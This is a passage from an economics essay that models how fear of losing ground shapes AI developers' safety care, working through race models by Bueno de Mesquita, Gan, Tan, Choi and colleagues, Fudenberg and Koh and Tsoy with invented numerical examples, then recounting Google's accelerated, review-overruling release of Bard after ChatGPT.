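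| Share of all capital spending | 5% | 16% | 37% |

The percentages in the top row are judgments, and they matter more than anything else in the table. The low case takes the cloud contracts at face value. The high case assumes that AI developers will fail to honor many of them and that the cloud companies price others to keep customers. The rule for the defensive share also treats the four firms alike, but Meta's share is probably above the average, because it has no large cloud business to justify what it is building, and Microsoft's and Amazon's are probably below it.

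The evidence best fits a defensive share of 5 to 40 percent, most likely in the lower half of that range. The share was probably higher in 2023 and 2024, when the companies were already building but AI brought in much less cloud revenue. Even the low end of the range amounts to $39 billion a year, hundreds of times what Microsoft spent annually developing and marketing its browser when it was competing with Netscape.

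Better data could narrow the range considerably. The most useful figures would break down each company's computing capacity by use, separating search, advertising, research and outside customers, and listing the developers it has invested in apart from other customers. Researchers could also examine how a company's shares moved on days when it raised its spending plan without releasing other important news. But the best evidence would be the papers that executives read before approving a data center, if those papers estimate how much existing revenue the company would lose by not building it. These papers will probably become public only through lawsuits, as Microsoft's emails about OpenAI did.

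## How fear of losing ground can reduce care for safety

Even if only a modest share of the spending is defensive, the fear behind it could affect how carefully firms build AI. A firm that fears a rival can spend more, but it can also test less. Economists call it a race to the bottom when competition leads each firm to take less care over safety than they would all choose together.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* summarizes it, each competitor can rationally cut its own safety work to win, even when this creates a high risk of a calamity in which nobody wins. Four more recent models show in more detail when this happens. They cover competitors in general, so this section extends them to incumbents, and its numerical examples are invented.

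### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays success. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

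A much simpler example shows why. Suppose the first firm to build AGI gains 100 if the AGI is safe, while every firm loses 100 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a firm puts a share x of its budget into speed, its AGI has a probability x of causing a disaster. The firm's chance of winning is its speed divided by the total speed of all the firms. The firms don't mind how long the race takes.

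When one of n equal firms speeds up slightly, it sometimes wins where a rival would otherwise have won. The risk of disaster is about the same whichever of them wins, so the firm's gain is the prize itself, worth 100 × (1 − x) on average. But speeding up also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the firm would have won anyway. That would cost it 200, the lost prize plus the damage. The firm stops adding speed when the gain and the cost are equal:

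100 × (1 − x) × (n − 1)/n = 200 × x, which gives x = (n − 1)/(3n − 1)

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Expected result for the winner | Expected result for each loser | Average over all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 60 | −20 | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 50 | −25 | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 45 | −27 | −9 |
| 10 | 31% | 38 | −31 | −24 |

When more firms compete, a firm that holds back is more likely to lose to a rival, so its caution does less to prevent a disaster and makes it miss more opportunities.

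With four firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI, yet all four race. A firm that dropped out would give up its chance at the prize and still suffer if another firm caused a disaster, so it could expect to lose about 25 instead of 9. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens when the number of firms exceeds a critical number, which is three in the example. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, Dziuda explains that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This would help explain why some leaders of AI companies warn about the technology's dangers while investing heavily in it. It doesn't show that they are sincere, since a leader who privately thought the danger was small would also invest.

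Larger budgets always bring AGI sooner in this model, but they can make it safer or more dangerous. Suppose the firms in the example now prefer earlier gains, with an interest rate of 10 percent, and a firm spending everything on speed would have a hazard of 0.1 a year. If every budget then grows tenfold, the risk of disaster falls from 23.9 to 21.4 percent with two firms, stays at 25 percent with three, and rises from 26 to 27 percent with four.

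Each firm decides how much care to take by comparing winning now with letting the race continue. With two firms, the race is worth something to both, and larger budgets make it worth more because the prize is likely to come sooner. A firm therefore loses less by not winning immediately and can take more care. With four firms, larger budgets bring forward an expected loss, so each firm has more reason to win before another does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect of larger budgets on care reverses at the same critical number of firms at which AGI stops being worth having.

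The finding that more competitors make each firm less careful depends on what else changes when a firm enters. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that each developer has the same computing power however many others there are. If the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers, they put 11 percent of their computing power into making models more capable when there are two of them, 50 percent when there are three, and the maximum of 95 percent when there are four. But if every extra developer adds a danger of its own, each may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises in Gan's examples, which go up to five developers, so a newcomer can make the industry more dangerous without making the others less careful.

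### Adding an older business

Now suppose one of two firms, the incumbent, has an older business worth 100, which it will lose if the other firm, a newcomer, builds safe AGI first. If a disaster would also destroy that business, the incumbent puts 24 percent of its budget into speed, compared with 20 percent when neither firm had anything to protect. The newcomer raises its share to 21 percent in response, and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 23 percent.

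If the older business would survive a disaster, the incumbent has even less reason to be careful. It then puts 30 percent into speed and the newcomer 24 percent, and the risk reaches 27 percent. The newcomer has no more to gain than before, but losing to a faster, less careful incumbent is more dangerous for it. According to UChicago Harris, this response also works in the other direction, so if one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too.

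Gan's model leads to a similar conclusion by another route. It follows developers from AI that can automate the engineering of AI models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer weighs an extra month of delay against the danger that the delay would remove. The least reduction in danger for which it will accept the month is:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × Π / (Π + N × B)

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly interest rate, and κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning. Π is the winner's prize, and B is what each developer keeps regardless of who wins, provided there is no catastrophe. With three developers, an interest rate of 0.25 percent a month, a κ of 0.075 and a prize three times B, a developer would accept a month's delay only if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If a single rule set the same pace for all three,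 they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025, because slowing down together would not change who wins.

Now suppose each developer is a threatened incumbent that would lose half of B unless it won. The amount that depends on winning rises from 3 to 3.5 times the original B, and the amount each developer keeps regardless falls by half. The reduction in hazard needed to justify a delay rises to about 0.113, so each developer will turn down some delays it would have accepted before. Profit from an older business therefore encourages haste only to the extent that a rival's success would take it away.

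These figures are illustrations rather than estimates of how AI companies behave. Gan assumed that racing developers would put half their computing power into making models more capable, and chose κ to produce that result. The formula is more useful for showing which profits make a firm hurry than how much it hurries.

### When the size of the disaster drops out

One might expect a large enough disaster to make any firm stop. Tan argues that it will not if the disaster would hit both competitors equally. In this model, two players can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so becomes the leader. V is the value of AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, S is the follower's share of the value, D is what a disaster costs each player and I is the cost of deploying. The expected payoffs are:

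Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger than the second. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it cancels, and the two are equal when:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose deploying costs 8, AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the follower gets no share of the value. Each player then prefers leading to following once AGI is worth more than 10, however bad a disaster would be. But if each player would lose 100 in a disaster, deploying is better than neither player deploying only when AGI is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". At a value of 20, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower 20, although both would lose nothing if neither deployed. If each player would lose 400 in a disaster, the range widens to between 10 and 110.

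Tan assumes that both players would lose the same amount in a disaster and leaves unequal losses to later research, but the algebra can be extended to cover them. Suppose one player would lose 100 in a disaster and the other would lose 400. At a value of 20, the first expects to lose 12 by leading and 20 by following, and the second expects to lose 72 by leading and 80 by following. Each is better off by 8 if it leads. The loss from the disaster still cancels out because each player compares its own payoffs in the two roles. This depends on each player losing as much from a disaster its rival causes as from one it causes itself.

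Unequal losses do matter if the players don't trust each other's safety work. Suppose each believes that its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 78 percent. Each then thinks that leading would reduce the risk of disaster by two percentage points. For the player that would lose 100 in a disaster, that reduction is worth 2, and the value of AGI above which it prefers to lead falls from 10 to 7.5. For the player that would lose 400, the reduction is worth 8, which covers the cost of deploying, so it prefers to lead whatever AGI is worth. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Players who fear a disaster most will hurry most if they also think their own AGI is safer than their rival's.

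The cancellation is limited because it applies only to the comparison between leading and following. At a value of 20, both players would do better to wait, and neither has reason to deploy unless it expects the other to. That expectation can arise as in the earlier model of technology adoption. If both know that AGI will eventually be worth more than 35, each expects the other to deploy then and so wants to move slightly earlier. Repeating this reasoning brings deployment back, step by step, to a value of 10. If both knew that the value would never reach 35, they could safely wait. A larger disaster would then help, because it raises the value at which either player would deploy alone.

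Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back can expect peace to continue, so that a more destructive war deters both sides. AI developers are in Tan's position only if they believe that a rival will soon release something just as dangerous whatever they do. (In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms that are level can both pause for fear of a disaster that would end their profits.)

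An incumbent is more willing to lead if it has an existing business to protect. Suppose it would lose a business worth 6 if its rival deployed safe AGI first. It would then prefer leading to following once AGI is worth 4, whereas without that business AGI would have to be worth 10. If a disaster would destroy the business no matter who caused it, that loss cancels out of the comparison between leading and following, as D did, but the loss to a successful rival does not.

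But the newcomer still won't lead until AGI is worth 10, so an incumbent that knows this can keep testing until just before then. As in the earlier examples of preemption, the old profit affects who goes first more than it affects when they go. An incumbent that can't see how close its rival is might deploy at any value above 4, in case the newcomer is about to move. Secrecy between developers is therefore more dangerous when one of them has a business to protect.

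### Fear of missing out

In Tan's model, players can learn whether the technology is safe only by spending time on research. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two identical firms can also find out by releasing it. Each firm chooses whether to deploy a possibly unsafe product now or test it first and decide later. A firm that deploys early discovers whether the product is safe, and withdraws it if it isn't. If the product is safe and the rival enters later, the early firm keeps more than half of the market, because it has gathered user data or because users find switching troublesome.

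Suppose a safe product earns 100 in each of two periods, while an unsafe one earns nothing and costs 500 in damages. Each firm's product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. The firms use such similar methods that either both products are safe or neither is, and testing always finds the flaw. A firm that deploys early alone expects to lose 20 in the first period (80 percent of 100, minus 20 percent of 500). If both firms deploy early, they split the market and the damages, so each expects to lose 10. The table gives a firm's expected profit over both periods.

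| Share the first mover keeps | Both deploy early | Deploys early alone | Waits while the rival deploys | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 28 | 32 | 40 |
| 70% | 30 | 36 | 24 | 40 |
| 80% | 30 | 44 | 16 | 40 |

Both firms always do best by waiting together. But if the first mover keeps 80 percent, each gains by deploying early whatever the other does, so both do and earn 30 each instead of 40. This race to the bottom leaves the firms themselves worse off, even without counting the harm to the public. If the first mover keeps only 60 percent, both wait.

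At 70 percent, each firm should do what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to wait, waiting yields 40 rather than 36, and if it expects the rival to deploy, deploying yields 30 rather than 24. Either expectation can prove correct, and Choi and colleagues describe the worse outcome, in which both deploy, as a race driven by fear of missing out. Both firms might truthfully say that they would prefer to test for longer and are deploying only because the other is.

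This kind of race depends partly on the example's assumption that a firm deploying early alongside its rival bears only half the loss it would bear if it deployed early alone. That is reasonable if the harm rises with the number of users and the two firms share a fixed number of them. But two flawed products might cause two separate disasters. If each firm had to pay the full 500, deploying alongside a rival would bring an expected loss of 20 over both periods, and at a 70 percent share both firms would wait.

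Choi and colleagues find that a race is more likely when firms use similar technologies. If one firm's product is safe, a similar rival product probably is too, so the firm that enters the market first is more likely to face competition later and has more to gain from an established position. Frontier developers use broadly similar methods, which fits this condition. The evidence for a large first-mover advantage is weaker because leads among public models were short in 2025. A firm might still race if it believed the next lead would last.

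Choi and colleagues assume identical firms, so we have to add an incumbent to their model. Suppose that one firm would lose an older profit of 20 if its rival deployed a safe product first, but would keep it if both deployed together. Since the product is safe 80 percent of the time, waiting while the rival deploys costs the incumbent another 16 on average. At a 70 percent share, this lowers its expected profit from waiting alone from 24 to 8. If both firms wait, its profit is unchanged.

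Both outcomes are still possible. The newcomer should deploy early only if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that the incumbent will, but for the incumbent the threshold is only about 15 percent. A newcomer that knows how nervous the incumbent is may then expect an early release and prepare one of its own. The incumbent's desire to protect its existing profits can therefore help start a race, even if neither firm would want to deploy alone.

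At a 60 percent share, an old profit of the same size would not change the outcome. It would make the incumbent react more strongly, and the incumbent would follow if the newcomer deployed early. But the newcomer does better by waiting whatever the incumbent does, and an incumbent that knows this can wait too.

### Waiting for the other firm to experiment

Choi and colleagues also find the opposite problem, in which each firm wants its rival to take the risk. Suppose the chance that the products are unsafe rises to 25 percent, testing finds a flaw only 70 percent of the time, and the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. A firm that deploys early alone expects to lose 5. Its rival expects to earn 30, because it can watch what happens and enter only if the product is safe. If both wait, they must rely on their imperfect tests, and each expects to earn only about 6.

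The two firms together would earn 25 if at least one deployed early and 11 if both waited. But neither wants to be the one to deploy early, so both wait, as Google may have been doing with chatbots before ChatGPT.

Waiting is a mistake only from the point of view of the firms, which count just the damages they would have to pay. Those damages may be a small part of the harm. Choi and colleagues show that if a disaster would do society great harm, and the later period does not count for much more than the earlier one, the public is best off if nobody deploys early. The firms' reluctance to experiment would then protect other people, even though the firms are acting in their own interest.

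Having existing profits to protect does not by itself end this kind of waiting. If the incumbent would lose 30 to a safe rival that deployed first, watching the rival's experiment would be worth only 7.5 to it, so it would rather deploy at the same time and earn 12.5. But neither firm gains from deploying while the other waits, so the experiment never begins. The incumbent's fear of losing ground affects its decision only once another firm seems ready to deploy.

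In the cases that Choi and colleagues examine, a race to the bottom is most likely when the danger is moderate. As the product becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms first start to wait for each other and eventually agree that nobody should deploy. Their decisions depend on the danger as they see it, including how much of the damage they expect to pay for. If developers expect to pay little, they may race in conditions where they would otherwise have waited.

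### Reputation, customers and smaller disasters

None of the four models includes customers who will pay more for a safer product. Where such customers matter, safety work also helps a developer win, so shifting money from speed to safety does not necessarily reduce its chance of winning.

The models also leave out reputation, although the damages in Choi and colleagues' model could partly represent its loss. Blame can make a large difference because it falls mainly on the firm that caused the disaster. In the two-firm budget example, if the firm responsible would lose another 100 in business, each firm would put 12.5 percent of its budget into speed instead of 20 percent. In the example based on Tan's model, the value at which a player prefers to lead would rise from 10 to 35 if the leader alone faced an extra loss of 100. This loss does not cancel out, because a player can avoid it by letting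 the other go first.

How much this helps depends on the kind of disaster. If a catastrophe ruined every AI company, it would hardly matter which one customers blamed, and Tan's cancellation would apply almost fully. Most failures so far have been much smaller. A chatbot that leaks private conversations or gives dangerous medical advice mainly hurts its users and its developer, while rivals may even gain customers. A developer therefore has a stronger private reason to prevent such a failure than to reduce its small contribution to a shared danger. Competition could leave firms fairly careful about embarrassing mistakes and much less careful about the largest risks.

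## How having profits to lose can slow the race

A disaster bad enough to ruin the whole AI industry would end the profits of every firm in it. A firm that earns more has more to lose from such a disaster, so it ought to be more willing to slow down. Leaders of several AI developers have said they would like to slow down if others did the same.

### Leaders who would slow down if others did

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Alphabet's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He replied, "I think so," according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said he would prefer this, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. He seems to have been thinking more of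 rival countries than of rival firms. In the fuller version of his answer in Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*, he says that "geopolitical adversaries" are building the same technology at a similar pace.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei publicly called on AI firms to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would limit themselves.

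A firm gives up nothing by offering to slow down if everybody else does, as long as nobody expects that to happen. A firm in the lead might also welcome an agreement that kept its rivals behind, and critics have warned that government limits could mainly protect incumbents. But of the four chief executives, only Hassabis works for a company with a large older business that AI threatens, so protecting old profits can't be the main reason these executives want to slow down.

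### When a firm would rather stop

Fudenberg and Koh begin from the Davos remarks and ask why firms that would all prefer to slow down struggle to do so. In their model, two identical firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. Development may cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk of disaster depends only on how advanced the leader is, so a follower adds no risk. Once both firms have stopped, the risk is gone and each keeps earning from what it has built.

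Suppose a firm earns 100 a year from AI, and another year of development would add 10 a year. The firm would gain 10 percent of its income, but it would also run the risk of losing all of it. It should therefore go on as long as:

extra profit from the next step / profit that a disaster would end > hazard

The interest rate cancels out because the gain and the loss would both last forever. At a hazard of 5 percent a year, this firm continues.

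Fudenberg and Koh don't separate old profits from new ones, but the rule is easy to extend. Suppose the firm also earns 400 a year from an older business that rivals can't threaten but a disaster would end. The next step still adds 10, but that is now only 2 percent of what the firm would lose. This is less than the hazard, which is still 5 percent, so the firm stops.

Now suppose rivals can take some of the 400. Falling a step behind would cost the firm 40 of it, and getting a step ahead would win 40 from a rival in the same position, as might happen between two cloud companies. The next step is then worth 50, or 10 percent of 500, so the firm again continues.

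| The older business | Gain from the next step | Profit a disaster would end | Ratio | At a 5 percent hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 10% | Goes on |
| Safe from rivals, but not from a disaster | 10 | 500 | 2% | Stops |
| Safe from both | 10 | 100 | 10% | Goes on |
| Moves toward whichever firm is ahead | 50 | 500 | 10% | Goes on |

Secure profits give a firm reason to be cautious only if an AI disaster would threaten those profits. Search advertising would hardly survive a catastrophe that wrecked the economy, but it could easily survive one that only led governments to ban chatbots.

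One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows a similar effect within a single market, where AI lowers the cost of a product that both firms sell. If the highest price any buyer would pay rises from five to seven times the initial unit cost, the firms stop less than half as far along. They already earn good margins, so further savings add proportionally less to their profits.

The case of Google and OpenAI is more difficult because OpenAI has no search business for Google to win, so pulling ahead would not add to Google's old profit, though falling behind could reduce it. If OpenAI stopped, a further step would bring Google only the 10, and Google would stop too. If OpenAI went on, stopping would cost Google 50 a year and would not remove the danger, which depends on the leader. An entrant with no older business gains 10 percent from the next step, so at a 5 percent hazard it goes on. Even an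 incumbent whose old profits were safe would then have no reason to stop alone. Secure profits can slow this kind of race only if every developer near the front has them, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not.

The restraint also weakens if the danger continues after development stops, as it might if harmful models were already in wide use. Stopping then avoids only the increase in danger from the next step. Suppose that step would permanently raise the hazard by half a percentage point a year, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that a firm with 2 percent to gain should stop if the hazard is already 5 percent a year, but continue if it is already 20 percent. At the higher hazard, the firm's future profits are worth much less, so it has less reason to protect them. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

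### Seeing a rival stop, and trusting it to

Transformer describes the AI companies as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Strictly, that means each would go on even if it were certain the others would stop. The two cloud companies face this dilemma when the hazard is between 2 and 10 percent. Each hopes to win 40 from the other, but if both take the step, these gains cancel out, and each is left with an extra 10 and a chance of losing 500. Only an enforceable agreement would help them.

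Above 10 percent, each firm would rather stop as long as the other does too, so they need confidence in each other more than enforcement. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by this point at the latest. A firm that stops knows that its rival will see it and have no reason to go on alone.

In practice it may take time to notice. Suppose that the hazard is 15 percent a year, that each year of development adds 10 percent to a firm's profit and takes 8 percent from its rival's, and that a firm notices on average six months after its rival stops. With an interest rate of 10 percent, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these values for a firm now earning 100 a year:

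| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 1,000 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm follows when it notices | 977 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival follows when it notices | 901 |
| Both race until there is a disaster | 435 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | 303 |

Each firm would rather be second to stop than first, so both may hold out for a while. But holding out gains little and costs both a lot, so the delay should be short. With these numbers, a race between two firms that trusted each other could continue forever only if each took at least 13 years on average to notice that the other had stopped.

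Distrust does far more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other might keep racing whatever happens. A firm that stops first then gets 901 if its rival follows and 303 if it doesn't, compared with 435 from racing, so stopping first is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 22 percent likely to follow. Below that level, the firms race until disaster even if both would have been willing to stop. If noticing takes three years instead of six months, the threshold rises to 38 percent. Amodei's remark about geopolitical adversaries fits this part of the model better than the part about identical firms, since he was describing a rival he did not expect to stop.

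Faster detection usually helps, but Fudenberg and Koh found an exception. Two firms with moderate trust might be able to stop on an agreed date. But if each could quickly check whether the other had stopped, each would be tempted to continue a little longer and check first, and the agreement could collapse. A firm would risk stopping without any agreement only if detection were faster still.

An AI company that has released nothing for six months may have stopped developing new models, or it may be training a much stronger one. The company would struggle to prove that it had stopped, even if it wanted its rivals to know.

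### A leader that pauses while others catch up

In the first model, the only way a firm can hold back is to stop permanently. In Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed, and there is danger only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means developing no faster than safety research allows.

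Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and each firm's progress adds 10 percent a year to its own profit and takes 8 percent from its rival's, as before. Assume also that the hazard is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow by an extra 1 percent a year. A firm that races while its rival paces gains an extra 5 percent. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with these two figures:

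| Hazard while the leader is ahead of safety | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1 percent a year | Firms race, and lasting restraint is not an equilibrium |
| Between 1 and 5 percent | Firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 5 percent | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing at every point is not |

A leader may pause here while its rival keeps developing at full speed. The rival creates no new danger while it catches up. The leader gives up some of its advantage, and once the firms are level, both keep pace with safety. In the middle range, however, the leader pauses only if it expects the rival to slow down after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races would earn 0.3396 per unit of current profit by pausing until the rival draws level, and 0.3448 by racing from the start. A leader already far ahead of safety may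 also decide that waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

Secure profits should make such a pause more likely. If each firm also had an older business four times as large as its AI business, the same gains and losses would be a fifth as large relative to its total profit, and the limits in the table would fall to roughly 0.2 and 1 percent. A leader would then have reason to slow down at dangers that would not slow a pure AI company. But the model assumes identical firms. If the follower were an entrant with no other business to lose, it might catch up with the leader and then keep racing.

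Secrecy matters more here than in the first model. In one version of the model, a firm's work becomes visible only when it deploys a new system, so it can build up a hidden lead before its rival responds. The formulas imply that pacing can survive a delay of up to seven years at a hazard of 3 percent, but only about 17 months at 1.5 percent. Developers usually release models sooner than that, so secrecy would be a serious obstacle only when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

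### When the threat of entry changes prices but not safety

In both of these models, a disaster ruins everybody. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies much smaller failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. In this paper, a developer sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, which suffer when the AI model fails. The developer pays nothing for these accidents, but it still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

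Tsoy finds that a developer threatened by an entrant lowers its fees rather than cutting its investment in safety. Suppose a model is worth 100 to a customer, safety work would add another 20, and the developer and the customer split the benefit equally. The developer can charge 50 without the safety work and 60 with it. If an entrant offers the customer a deal worth 40, only the benefit above 40 is left to split, and the fees fall to 30 and 40. The developer earns less, but the safety work still raises its fee by 10.

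This counts against the idea that competition always makes developers less careful, but only for failures that customers notice and care about. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where most of the harm falls on people who never bought the model. Tsoy also does not model a race, so safety work costs the developer money but never makes it fall behind a rival.

### A reputation shared across products

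An incumbent that sells AI under the same name as its other products has more to lose from its own mistakes than a newcomer does. If a scandal drives away a tenth of a firm's customers, a newcomer earning 100 loses 10, while an incumbent earning 500 loses 50. A test that prevents the scandal is therefore worth five times as much to the incumbent. This is a plausible reason for Google's caution before ChatGPT's release. Unlike the fear of a shared disaster, this incentive to be careful still applies when a rival is about to release something just as dangerous, because customers mostly blame the firm whose product failed.

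But sharing a name across products can also make a firm hurry. If the company looks out of date, customers may leave and stop buying its other products too. Suppose an untested release has a one-in-ten chance of causing the scandal, and a delay for testing would lose the firm 2 percent of its customers. Testing is then worth 5 to the incumbent and 1 to the newcomer, while the delay costs them 10 and 2. The shared reputation makes both amounts five times larger for the incumbent, so the delay still costs more than testing is worth, and both firms skip the test. A shared reputation makes the incumbent more careful only if a scandal would spread to its older products more than a reputation for slowness would.

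That seems likely for office software and cloud services, where businesses want reliability and switch suppliers slowly. It is less clear for search, where users have a reason to leave if a rival offers a better assistant. An incumbent can also limit the risk to its reputation by launching a product under another brand or letting a company it partly owns release one first.

### Assets that a court can take

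A newcomer with little money has less to fear from a lawsuit. Suppose an accident has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 million of harm, and a precaution costing $3 million would prevent it. Without the precaution, a firm with assets of $1 billion expects to pay $5 million in damages, so it takes the precaution. A firm with assets of $100 million can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay only $1 million and skips the precaution. The legal scholar Steven Shavell described this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. On this reasoning, Alphabet or Microsoft should be more careful than a start-up with the same model.

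The advantage shrinks as the harm grows. If the accident would do 100,000 of harm, even the richer firm would spend at most 10 to prevent an expected loss of 1,000, because a court could never take more than the firm has. Bankruptcy limits what any company can pay for a catastrophe, and after the worst catastrophes there might be no working court to sue in. Victims also have to prove which model caused the harm, and that could be difficult if criminals used several.

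How an incumbent invests matters too. If Google's own Gemini model causes the harm, victims may be able to claim against the company that earns the search profits. But shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested, so Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI put much less of their older wealth within a court's reach. By paying newcomers to develop frontier models, incumbents have moved some of the risk into companies with less to seize. (Anthropic and OpenAI are no longer poor, but they have also promised much of their money to suppliers.)

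Tsoy finds that making developers liable for their customers' accidents has mixed effects. New penalties encourage care by making each accident more expensive, but they also make AI less profitable, so the developer gains less from improving it. If the customer was already paying for accidents and the law only moves that cost to the developer, the developer raises its fees by the same amount and neither changes how much care it takes. If the victims are outsiders whom nobody compensated before, the liability is a new penalty.

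### Fewer racers

An incumbent that keeps others out of the market could also slow the race, since more competitors generally means more risk. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh's first model, the market grows by 30 percent with each unit of progress, the more advanced firm gets a larger share of it, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and keeps rising. By their formulas, two evenly matched rivals would run a 78 percent chance of disaster before stopping, compared with 44 percent for a firm whose only rival never got started. If two active rivals could agree on the stopping date that suited them both best, the chance would be 22 percent.

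A monopolist is thus much safer here than two rivals, but twice as dangerous as two rivals that cooperate, because it still gains by taking the last customers from its lagging rival, whereas two cooperating firms have nothing to win from each other. The monopolist also counts only its own profits as lost in a disaster. Nobody outside the industry influences when it stops.

Deterrence may also fail to produce this calmer market. An incumbent that builds data centers to keep newcomers out will usually want to use them, and more computing power lets it train stronger models sooner. It has to keep building to deter entry, so it may keep racing even if no newcomer ever enters. The most important entrants are also already in the market, and incumbents have funded several of them. Amazon and Google could perhaps slow Anthropic by withholding computing capacity, but they have signed contracts to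 supply it for years and would lose a large customer if they stopped.

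## What firms did about safety when a rival threatened them

Before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, no rival seriously threatened Google's search business. If a valuable reputation makes an established firm careful, Google should have been careful during that period. It had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, and kept it from the public. Less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, Google released a chatbot against the advice of some of its own reviewers.

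### Google before and after ChatGPT

In August 2022 Google let outsiders try LaMDA through its AI Test Kitchen app, but only in a few structured scenarios, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. Even Google's engineers could find it hard to get access to its most advanced models.

Executives explained this caution at a staff meeting in December 2022, after employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* (2023) reports that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, said wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google and that it was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup". The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* (2022) and Gizmodo describe the same meeting, but both relied on CNBC and so don't independently confirm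 its account. Dean was also speaking about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when caution was a more flattering explanation than slowness. The restricted demonstrations in August are better evidence, because Google chose them before ChatGPT's launch, when it did not yet have to explain why it was behind.

The policy was already changing by the time of the meeting. According to a New York Times report that the Deccan Herald reprinted in January 2023, Sundar Pichai had declared a "code red", and a council of senior executives had met to review product plans less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023, along with a version of search with chatbot features. The report relies mainly on Google slides and two people who knew the plans.

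The newspaper also described a fast-track process in the slides called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Google would look for ways to let development teams review their own work, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. (Sam Altman replied on Twitter that this obviously meant "increase", and that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful.)

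Google planned to lower its standards more for some products than for others. For chatbot search, its priorities were getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation. For other products, it would only try to curb hateful or dangerous output, not prevent it. The product closest to Google's established source of profit was thus supposed to get the most care, as one would expect from a company worried about its reputation.

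*Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what followed. It is a Bloomberg report that draws on 18 current and former employees and internal documents. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, told the group reviewing products for ethical problems that it might have to compromise. A product would still need a perfect score on child safety, but 80 or 85 percent might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

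Google employees who tested its new chatbot, Bard, reported that it gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash and advice on scuba diving that could kill. In February 2023, nearly 7,000 employees viewed an internal message asking Google not to launch it. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team had written that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards and called it an "experiment".

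Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. In her reply, she did not dispute that the reviewers had advised against launching. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it.

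### How far the threat explains the change

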